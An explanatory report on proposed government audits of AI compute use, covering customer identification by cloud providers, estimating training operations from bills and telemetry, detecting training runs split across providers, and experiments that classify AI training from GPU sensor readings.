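# Regular government audits of AI computing use: finding misuse and informing policy

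## What a government audit of AI compute would look for

In a government audit of AI compute, officials or auditors who answer to them check what companies report about the computing power they own, rent out or use for AI. "Compute" means both this computing power and the amount of calculation a company uses. Researchers propose these audits to catch people who misuse large amounts of compute and to give governments facts on which to base later rules. Most of the methods have been proposed but not put into practice. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks that the US export-control agency could introduce within about a year. They rate audits of the compute that cloud companies supply as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

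### Why advanced AI needs so many chips, and who has them

Developers build an AI model by training it, which means using software to adjust the model's internal numbers repeatedly until it predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both require vast numbers of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one operation (or FLOP, short for "floating-point operation"). AI chips, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia designs, perform many operations at once. A cluster is a group of linked machines that can work on one task together, and a workload is the task itself, such as training a model.

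Developers want more chips because a model's performance on its training task improves predictably with more compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to the research group Epoch AI was for the model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

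For inference, one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but a company that serves millions of people runs many copies and needs thousands. This difference in scale greatly affects what an auditor can see.

Few companies can afford hardware on this scale. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. But the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of them. Google's chips serve its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, as well as other Google products and outside cloud customers. Rivals also rent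 from each other. SpaceX reports in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that Anthropic has agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at its Colossus sites.

A regulator would learn little about who uses AI chips from a register of who owns them, so many proposals start with the compute provider, a company that makes the chips available for use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to companies that supply only their own AI teams, so that a large technology company cannot avoid the rules by calling its use internal.

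### Why compute can be counted

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of AI, alongside data and algorithms, and Sastry and colleagues argue that it is by far the easiest to oversee. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and the original stays where it was. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, so capacity in use by one user is unavailable to others, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect it. Chips also have serial numbers and known speeds. They are very hard to make, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, so a developer who wants to avoid being counted cannot easily produce its own.

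Avellar and Grunewald distinguish the total number of operations a customer has used over a period from the number per second that the customer's chips can perform. The total matters for a compute threshold on training, which is an amount of compute above which a legal duty such as reporting applies. The rate matters if a government wants to cap how much capacity a customer can hold at any moment.

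The case for these audits has weak points, most of which its proponents acknowledge. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures do not show which models run inside. Compute is also only a rough measure of danger. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. And because better algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires, abilities that once needed a reportable training run can later be reached with runs below a fixed threshold.

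Few AI developers publish their compute figures, though they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that only IBM and Writer reported how much compute their final training run used. Developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

### Records, reports, identity checks, audits and inspections

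Discussions of compute oversight often fail to distinguish between five activities that different people carry out at different times and for different purposes. Suppose a cloud company rents several thousand chips to a start-up for three months.

The cloud company's record keeping consists of noting which machines the start-up used and for how long, which it has to do to send a bill. Heim and colleagues stress that providers already do much of this and that it requires no judgement about what the customer is doing. Reporting begins when the company sends some of this information to an authority, either at set intervals or because something, such as a very large training run, has triggered a duty to report. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers should keep the records and hand them over only on a lawful demand.

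Customer identification, which banks call "know your customer" or KYC, ideally happens before the start-up uses any computing power. The cloud company establishes the start-up's legal name, finds out who ultimately owns it, and compares those names with lists of barred parties. Even a perfect identity check cannot show what the start-up will run.

In a compute audit, someone other than the reporting company checks whether its reports are true and complete, for instance by comparing them with usage logs and bills. Avellar and Grunewald describe two kinds of audit that a government could order separately. One would check whether a company really performed its identity checks, and the other how much compute a provider supplied to each customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for outside scrutiny of a developer's whole safety and security practice. Confirming a training-compute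 figure would be a small part of such an audit.

On-site inspectors can find machines that appear in no record, which an auditor working from paper cannot. They learn much less about what those machines were doing last month, and a determined host can fool them. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with ties to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already left. Inspectors need a reliable list of the equipment that should be present, and they need to check that the equipment works.

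A government can have any of these without the others. A regulator that requires reports but doesn't audit them has to trust what the company says, and an audit that checks only a provider's own records will miss whatever the provider left out.

### Kinds of misuse, and the traces they leave

Compute data is better suited to detecting unannounced training above a threshold than any other offence. A frontier training run occupies thousands or tens of thousands of chips for months, and Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably recognise one and estimate its size using information they mostly already hold. Training and inference also look different from outside, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby.

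The totals, however, do not show whether a customer trained one large model or several small ones, so Heim and colleagues would have providers ask for evidence. They also do not show what data went in or what the model can do. If the trend that Epoch AI describes continues, frontier training runs will reach nine months around 2027. Avellar and Grunewald propose reports twice a year, so such a run would span at least two reports, and each part might fall below the threshold unless somebody adds them together. A developer can also deliberately keep each part below the threshold by splitting the work among providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as the main limitation of billing records, since each provider's data cover only its own customers, and chips that a developer owns privately do not appear.

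Auditors would detect use by a barred customer mainly from ownership papers and payments, because the machines behave identically whoever is paying. The amount of computing helps slightly, when a customer uses far more than its stated business would explain. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory with unusually heavy use. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, since a capable adversary can set up or buy a front company whose business fits.

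Compute data is poorly suited to detecting cyberattacks and fraud that people carry out with AI. A fraudster who asks a commercial chatbot for a thousand deceptive emails adds almost nothing to the cluster's load, and the cloud company hosting the chatbot sees only the developer's heavy overall use, while the developer holds the text of the requests. Attackers can also avoid commercial services by running a stolen or openly released model on modest hardware. Some attacks might be detectable by their scale. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses the search for exploitable software flaws, where using more inference brings better results, so a heavy user might stand out. However, it expresses doubt that this use would be, or remain, unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice. Compute records are more useful after an attack, when investigators want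 to connect an account to a person.

Theft of computing time means running one's own work on somebody else's chips. Power and usage data can come close to proving it, for example when machines that should be idle draw power or a cluster does more work than its owner has scheduled, but they can't identify the thief. Sastry and colleagues mention monitoring energy and usage as a way to notice intruders, whom the owner can then shut out. Theft is harder to detect if the thief logs in with a real customer's stolen password, because the provider's logs then look like ordinary paid use. It is discovered only when the customer disputes the bill or an auditor asks what the customer actually ran.

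The remaining kind is a developer using its chips differently from what it declared. This counts as misuse only if the developer has promised or been ordered to divide its compute in some way. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Proposals for orders are multiplying. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would let the government require companies to devote set shares of their compute to outside customers and to safety research. The Institute for Progress proposes that, once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, policy should push compute away from the risky activities and towards safety work or serving users.

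An auditor could check part of this by separating training from inference. But developers also run inference for their own research, with AI agents that write code and conduct experiments, so a high inference share does not prove that customers got the compute. Telling safety research from research that makes models more capable is harder still, because the two can involve the same kind of job on the same chips and, as Gan notes, honest safety research sometimes advances capability. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests software that labels each job sent to a cluster and, separately, the logs of internal AI agents. It also warns that companies sort their activities differently, so the resulting shares may not be comparable. To detect this kind of misuse, an auditor would need access to the developer's internal job descriptions, which its own staff wrote.

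### Catching violations and learning about trends

The same reports could also help a government even when it suspects no one of misuse. Officials might want to know how fast demand for compute is growing, whether universities and small firms are losing access to it, or how much electricity it uses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats this monitoring of the field as separate from verifying particular companies' claims, and the data requirements differ.

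Trend data can be rough. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which is precise enough to chart the industry but not to show that anyone exceeded a legal limit. Trend data does need wide coverage and categories that stay the same from year to year. Files gathered only on suspicious customers would give a badly skewed picture of ordinary use. To establish a violation, an investigator needs a named customer, dates, and a complete total.

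Heim and colleagues propose giving governments aggregated, anonymous statistics for policy, while providers keep the detailed records and release them when an investigation or a specific rule requires it. They compare the closer checks to selective tax audits, with spot checks for lower-risk activity and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. The arrangement protects customers but makes enforcement harder. If a developer splits a training run between two providers, each provider's total looks ordinary, and no one sees a reason to ask for the details. To catch it, someone has to combine named records from several providers. Sastry and colleagues warn that such a collection would be a uniquely attractive target for commercial and foreign spies.

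## The data an audit needs and how it would be checked

Cloud companies need to know who their customers are before they can keep the detailed records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require an identification scheme like the one banks follow. An executive order issued in October 2023, the same month as the paper, included a similar measure for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

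### Which customers would have to identify themselves

Egan and Heim would apply the scheme only to customers above a compute threshold, which they suggested initially setting near the amount used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into operations, so a provider could tell that a customer was approaching the threshold without looking at what the customer was running.

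A provider often doesn't know in advance how much compute a customer will use, so Egan and Heim propose that providers set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and cut off any customer who reaches it without completing the identity check. They expect most customers either to exceed the threshold from the outset or never to come near it, because frontier developers use vastly more compute than everyone else. Providers also usually know about large orders beforehand. Heim and Egan (2023) noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment they sent to the US export-control agency two months later, that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

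The identity check resembles the one for opening a business bank account. The company would give its name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and list its directors, senior managers and board members. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and identity-document numbers. The provider would check these details against government registries and ask in general terms what the compute was for. Where relevant, it would also look into anyone the customer was subletting the chips to, since otherwise it would know only the first reseller and not who was renting from it.

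After that, the provider would watch for changes. A customer might order much more than its stated project needs, or its usage might look like training when it had said it would only run a finished model.

Little of this data would reach the government, because providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile defined by officials. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile include companies that are on US sanctions and export-control lists, have strong links to a country of concern, or have unclear funding. Evidence of such links could include an owner's nationality, a director's affiliation or a large flow of data to that country. The profile would also cover anyone who asked for far more compute than today's leading models need. Providers would keep a record of each large request they granted or refused, in case investigators needed it later.

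This information identifies the customer if the customer has told the truth. A well-funded buyer can use a shell company to conceal its identity, and Egan and Heim concede that providers would struggle to verify customers' stated plans. But there are few customers, so a provider could investigate each one closely. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky clients, which sometimes includes commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

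### What providers already hold, and what customers can fake

Heim and a larger group of colleagues, including Egan, later asked how much a provider could learn about a customer's activity without reading the customer's code. They give providers four roles: keeping records, securing data centres and the models inside them against theft and sabotage, verifying what customers say about themselves and their work, and enforcing the rules by limiting or cutting off customers who break them.

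An audit depends mainly on record keeping and verification. Heim and colleagues want enforcement kept separate from verification, because a provider may have to act on a police tip about a violation its own checks missed, and because not every violation it finds calls for disconnecting the customer. Providers can already suspend an account easily, but they can't block one model and leave the customer's other work alone, because they would have to see the customer's code or data to know which model was running.

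The group sorted the available data into five categories, using providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table below gives its assessment of each category.

| Data | Do providers hold it? | Can the customer falsify it? | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information: names, addresses, payment details, places of log-in | Yes | Much of it | Who claims to be using the chips |
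| Billing records: type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all | The most that the customer could have computed |
| Cluster telemetry: power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in performance | Which machines work together, and probably on what type of task |
| Machine telemetry: how busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance | A closer estimate of the operations performed, and the type of task |
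| Code, training data and settings | No | Unclear | Which model the customer trained, and on what |

Billing records are the most reliable source of data because a customer cannot get the chips without ordering them. They also show how the chips are linked. A customer who orders tens of thousands of chips joined by very fast connections probably intends to train a large model, since a company that only serves a finished model can run copies of it on many smaller groups of chips.

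Telemetry, the routine measurements that providers take from their machines, reveals more about the task but is easier to distort. A customer could disguise a training run by sending pointless traffic to the internet, leaving chips partly idle or using an inefficient training method. Each of these wastes expensive chip time. Heim and colleagues suggest that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the waste might be enough to deter customers, though they offer no measurements. A government or criminal group with a strong enough motive might accept the extra expense.

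Some telemetry is also hard for providers to collect. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer gets the whole machine and installs all the software on it, so the provider can't easily measure how busy each chip is. The provider still runs the network, so it can see which machines exchange data and how much.

Providers deliberately avoid inspecting customers' code and data, and Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to require them to do so. They hope instead for "confidential computing", which uses a sealed area, found in many recent processors, that even the machine's owner can't read. Software inside this area could examine a training run and issue a signed statement, such as "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations". An auditor could check the signature without seeing the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the versions built into AI chips did not yet work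 for jobs spread over many chips, which include all frontier training runs.

The same 2026 review rates the other methods by how soon governments could use them. Billing records are ready now. Workload classification, inferring the type of task from outside, is also ready, but only where customers aren't trying to defeat it. The review places identity checks slightly further off because providers would have to coordinate. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chip that count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Today's chips have counters, but their makers designed them to find software faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them.

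### Calculating how much a customer has computed

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or workload has consumed. The simplest version needs only the bill and one assumption:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

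Suppose a start-up rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a format developers commonly use for training. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the start-up performs about 3 × 10^25 operations.

At 100 per cent utilisation, which nobody reaches in practice, the total would be about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. The revoked US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. An auditor with only the bill could therefore conclude that the start-up did not do such a run on these chips, at least not in 16-bit arithmetic. To reach 10^26 at 40 per cent utilisation, it would have needed about 32,500 chips for the same 90 days, or its 10,000 chips for almost ten months.

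The ceiling depends on the number format, because H100s work about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training. In that format the ceiling for the same rental rises to about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the start-up could cross the reporting line if it kept its chips at 65 per cent of peak for the full three months. That would be very hard, but an auditor could no longer rule it out from the bill alone. Chips can record how many operations they perform in each format, though Heim and colleagues note that providers rarely collect such detailed data on individual customers.

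A regulator would have to state these assumptions in its rules, because small differences in them can change the answer greatly. Heim and Egan calculate that a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, which agrees with the formula. Heim and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent, but with the same 16-bit speed, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 for that cluster, more than 50 per cent above the threshold.

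Because the bill shows only a total, the auditor also has to guess how much of the compute went into the final model. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much compute over a whole project as in the final training run, since they try out many versions first. The start-up's 3 × 10^25 operations might therefore include a final training run of about 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so a European regulator could not tell from the bill whether the start-up's model exceeded that threshold.

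Heim and colleagues describe several ways providers can narrow the estimate by measuring instead of assuming. The most direct is to read the counters inside the chips. A provider without access to those can measure how much data moves in and out of each chip's memory, or how much power the machines draw. Power is a rough guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, and the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. The network's layout can also lower the ceiling for any single run. If half of the start-up's chips have no connection to the other half, they can't all have worked on the same job.

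### One audit cycle, step by step

Heim and colleagues sketch a procedure that combines these checks. The provider first lists the hardware set-ups it sells that are big enough for frontier training, which may be only a few. It then runs or simulates known jobs on each and records the telemetry as a baseline, so it can later compare customers' jobs with this baseline.

The cycle begins with a declaration of planned computing use. Suppose the start-up has passed its identity check and declares that it will use its 10,000 chips to train six small models, each using about 5 × 10^24 operations. All six would fall below the European threshold.

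Software then classifies the workload from its telemetry. A large training run has little traffic with the internet, and it keeps thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate and constantly exchanging data with one another. A service for the public is usually less busy at night. In research tests, classifiers have distinguished types of AI job with about 95 per cent accuracy, but the tests covered a narrower range of hardware and software than a commercial provider deals with. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In this case the software classifies the start-up's workload as training, which matches what the start-up said it would do.

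The provider next compares the declaration with the bill. The start-up has paid for 21.6 million chip-hours, which at 40 per cent utilisation comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations. Six models at 5 × 10^24 operations each add up to the same figure. If the start-up had declared only one such model, five-sixths of its compute would be unexplained.

But the total fits a single model of 3 × 10^25 operations just as well as six small ones, and that model would be at three times the European threshold. A spot check is the easiest way to start finding out which it was. The provider picks a few days at random and examines the network records. If the start-up is training its six models side by side, the chips should form six groups that don't exchange data with each other. If all 10,000 chips are working as one group, the start-up may be training the models one after another or training one big model.

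The provider then asks the start-up questions, as a bank does about an odd transfer. The start-up could show when each run began and ended, or hand over its training software's logs. It could forge those logs, but they would have to match the pauses and restarts in the provider's own records.

If the start-up's answers don't make sense, or it refuses to give any, the provider refers the case to the authority with the relevant records. The provider could also restrict the start-up's access while officials investigate. Most customers would never reach this stage, and the government would receive no information that names them.

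Heim and colleagues offer this as an example and did not test it. Its obvious weakness is that the provider does nearly all the work. A provider that refers a customer to the authorities may lose a contract worth a hundred million dollars. That gives it a reason to accept a weak explanation, so someone also has to check the provider.

### Splitting work among providers

A customer gains little by splitting its work within one cloud company to stay below a threshold. The company can add up the customer's use across all its data centres, and Egan and Heim think it probably already looks for customers who open several accounts to get round its terms.

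One way for a developer to split a training run among several providers is to use them in turn. Suppose it rents 32,500 H100s from each of three providers for 30 days and moves the partly trained model from one to the next. Together the rentals reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, but each provider counts only a third of that. Heim and colleagues would catch this by tracking the rate of use as well as the total. A customer with 32,500 chips is computing fast enough to reach that threshold within 90 days, and each provider could notice this from its own records.

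The developer can also use its providers at the same time. It rents 10,000 chips from each of four companies for 90 days, trains a copy of the model at each, and regularly merges the copies over the internet. Each provider sees the same rental as in the worked example, with a total of 3 × 10^25 operations and a bill that appears to rule out a run of 10^26. The four rentals together come to 1.2 × 10^26 operations. No provider has made a mistake, but none can see the violation because each sees only its own rental.

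In 2024 Heim and colleagues doubted that anyone could do this on a useful scale. Each new generation of models has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold lies just above today's models, a developer of the next generation would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. This is an obstacle for a developer aiming far above the threshold, but not for one that only wants to go slightly over it, as in the example with four providers.

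Slow connections were the other obstacle. The copies of a model normally have to exchange updates after every training step, which requires the very fast links found inside a data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that newer methods cut this exchange by a factor of up to 500. Start-ups have used such methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. A developer could lengthen or vary the gaps to make the traffic harder to recognise. These models are small by frontier standards and did worse on tests than others of their size, though their makers were mainly trying to prove that the method worked. The paper concludes that splitting has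 become much more feasible, and that work on identity checks and monitoring is not keeping up.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could still detect a job split among them (called "structuring", a term from banking) if they pooled their records. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they share data on large jobs with one another or with a central body. The shared records would identify customers by number instead of name to protect privacy.

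The proposed method has two stages. In the first, each provider compares every job with three limits: its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The suggested limit for total operations is 10^24 when the legal threshold is 10^26, low enough that the pieces of a split training run would still be noticed.

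In the second stage, the central body checks whether any of a customer's flagged jobs could together form a single run. It adds up jobs that followed one another, as well as jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data. If a combination exceeds the legal threshold, or the customer computes fast enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years, the body marks the customer for inspection. In the example with four providers, it would find four jobs under one customer number, with traffic between them, and calculate a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

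Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a training job would not help, because a customer can add fake activity to it but can't remove the computing that training requires. They aim to slow evasion rather than make it impossible. They would be satisfied if a frontier training run, which typically takes about 100 days, took three years or more for anyone who stayed under the limits, since the model would be out of date by then.

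Seferis and Fist support the method with reasoning but did not test it on real records. It would probably produce many false alarms. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent utilisation reach 10^24 operations in about a month. A cluster of roughly 2,000 to 2,700 H100s could reach 10^26 in three to four years, so every customer with a cluster of that size would face inspection. Seferis and Fist accept needless inspections because they expect few companies to be involved, but many firms nowhere near the frontier could now rent that much computing power.

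One way to defeat the method would be to train the parts of a model almost independently and join them at the end. The parts would then exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. Researchers have tried this on small models, but nobody knows whether it works for frontier models.

A simpler way is to lie about identity. The second stage starts from a customer number, so if the developer had rented from the four providers through four shell companies, the central body would see four unrelated customers and would not add up their computing use. Pooled records are therefore only as reliable as the identity checks behind them. Checks on beneficial owners help most, because four shell companies with the same owner could share one number.

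Providers might not need to pool everything. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. In one common version, both companies scramble both lists with their secret keys, so that a shared customer becomes the same string of characters on each list and the other customers remain unreadable. Providers could compare only customers close to the threshold, though the cutoff would have to be quite low, since each total in the four-provider example is less than a third of the threshold. Because the providers are rivals exchanging information about their customers, they would also need to know that competition law allows it. Egan and Heim ask the US authorities to publish guidance on this, and note that those authorities already say companies may share information about cyber threats.

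Pooling does not help find chips that never appear in a cloud company's records. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may also split their own hardware into scattered clusters to avoid having to register it.

### Who would audit, how often, and what each party would see

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute rules in Europe and the United States and the voluntary British approach have all relied on figures self-reported by developers. None of the three has set up an independent technical way to check them. The design proposals fill this gap in different ways, and none covers everything. Together, they would give the parties roughly the following view.

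| Party | What it would see | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Its own customers' identities, declarations, bills and telemetry | Continuously |
| Other providers | Whether a customer near the threshold also buys a lot from them | When a customer nears the threshold |
| Government | Total compute sold to each region of the world | Every six months |
| Government | Named records of high-risk or suspected customers | When a provider refers a case, or on lawful demand |
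| Auditor or inspector | A sample of the provider's identity files, usage logs and bills | At spot checks |

Heim and Egan proposed the six-monthly totals, which the US Commerce Department would collect even for customers below the threshold. Providers already track these figures for their own business, so the extra work would be small. A sudden rise in small rentals from one country might mean that developers there were splitting their training runs, or that they were sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. In either case, officials could investigate and adjust export rules if necessary. Stopping a run in progress would depend on the provider's continuous monitoring, since a typical frontier run could start and finish between two reports.

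Egan and Heim propose that a new unit in the Commerce Department carry out the audits, with help from export-control officials and the Treasury office that polices money laundering. The unit could make spot checks on providers and investigate suspicious customers itself. It could also order a provider to stop serving a customer, and fine providers who deliberately ignored the rules. They also propose paying employees who report violations, as US financial regulators do. They worry that the unit would know far less about the technology than the companies it supervised and might come to depend on them, so they want it to draw on outside researchers and foreign regulators with more experience.

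Governments could set up a chip registry, as Heim and colleagues suggest, to help auditors find what a provider has left out of its records. Sellers would have to record every sale or transfer of advanced AI chips. An auditor could then compare the number of chips a provider had bought with the number in its reports. If a provider had bought 100,000 chips but could account for only 90,000 as rented, in internal use or idle, the auditor would know to ask about the other 10,000.

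The arrangement works least well for companies that train AI models in their own data centres, as Google does. The provider and the customer are then the same firm, so nobody issues an independent bill, and the people who would check the declaration work for the company that made it. Heim and colleagues see similar risks where a cloud company has a large financial stake in a developer, because both gain from fast progress and might agree to file false reports. For such cases they propose a whistleblower scheme, rules that keep the two businesses independent enough, and direct inspections by the regulator. They also suggest licensing providers, so that one that reported falsely could lose the right to operate or to buy the newest chips.

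## Experiments on recognising AI training from a chip's power use and activity

The figure of about 95 per cent accuracy for software that identifies AI jobs comes from a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published sensor readings from 3,430 jobs and invited other researchers to work out, from the readings alone, which of 26 kinds of neural network each job was training. The readings covered seven measures of each GPU, including how busy it was, its memory use, its temperature and its power draw. Their own best program got 93 per cent right from one minute of readings from the middle of a job. It did worse with the first minute, probably because many jobs begin by loading data in much the same way. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*,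 Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) raised the accuracy to just over 95 per cent by using the whole recording instead of one minute.

An auditor would face a much harder task. Every job in the MIT collection was a training job, so the tests didn't show whether software could tell training from anything else. The researchers had also run the jobs themselves and had no reason to hide what they were doing. The 95 per cent figure may also be somewhat inflated. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have randomly assigned each GPU's recording either to the set the program learned from or to the set used to test it. GPUs working on the same job give similar readings, so the program may in effect have already seen some of the test jobs.

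### Why training looks different from other work

When a language model answers a request, the chip carries out a forward pass, running the input through the model's layers to get an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers contributed to its error, and an optimizer update, which changes those numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a developer can move this extra work around but can't train the model without it.

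A chip can work as hard running a model as training one if it processes three times as much text, so heavy computing alone does not identify training. Rahman and Tajdari ran non-training jobs on an Nvidia H100 in 286 configurations and measured how much calculation each did per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore also has to use changes in the readings over time.

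The optimizer update leaves the clearest trace. During this step the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory and does relatively little calculation, so its power draw dips briefly before the next forward pass begins. If several GPUs are training one model, they also exchange data after every step, which produces regular bursts of traffic.

Training would cause the same dips in power whether the model was learning to find tumours in scans or to write malicious software, so none of these methods can show whether training is harmful. But they also let an auditor work without seeing anyone's code or data, which is their main attraction for customers.

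### Reading the chip's own sensors

Rahman and Tajdari published the largest of these experiments in June 2026. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the chips' built-in sensors to record nine signals once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Reading these signals does not measurably slow the job, whereas an earlier method that used more detailed readings made jobs take at least 13 times as long.

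The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred simple decision trees. Rahman and Tajdari cut the recordings into 30-second windows and tested the classifier only on runs it had not learned from. It labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the other windows as training (its false positive rate). Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to flag the window. A regulator searching for secret training might accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers.

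Almost half of the training runs (421) were disguised as something else. In five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises that fooled the current classifier and then retrained it on them. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had been trained on. They also left one of the 20 families of disguise out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, which is a better guide to how it would perform in practice. On average it caught 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed with access to the classifier's inner workings.

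Those averages overstate how well the classifier would perform against someone hiding a training run, who would choose the disguise most likely to work. The detection rate fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families and was 42.6 per cent for the hardest. That family was one of those that required knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, so an auditor would have good reason to keep the software secret.

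Some disguises also made the rest of the computer draw more power. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop machine with a household power meter and found that the parts other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts under several families of disguise, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary jobs. The GPU's sensors could not measure this extra power, so an auditor who also measured power at the wall would catch some runs that the classifier missed.

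### Readings that the operator cannot change

These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company can reasonably assume they are when the customer it monitors controls only the software inside a rented virtual machine. The assumption is much less safe when the customer rents the physical machine itself, or when a government wants to monitor a company that owns its chips, because whoever controls the system software can make it report false values.

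Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that monitoring an owner would require. The chip would need a channel for its readings that the owner can't alter. It would have to sign the readings so that nobody could substitute others on the way to the auditor. The machine would also have to prove at start-up that it was running the genuine monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) write in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant channels for such readings do not yet exist.

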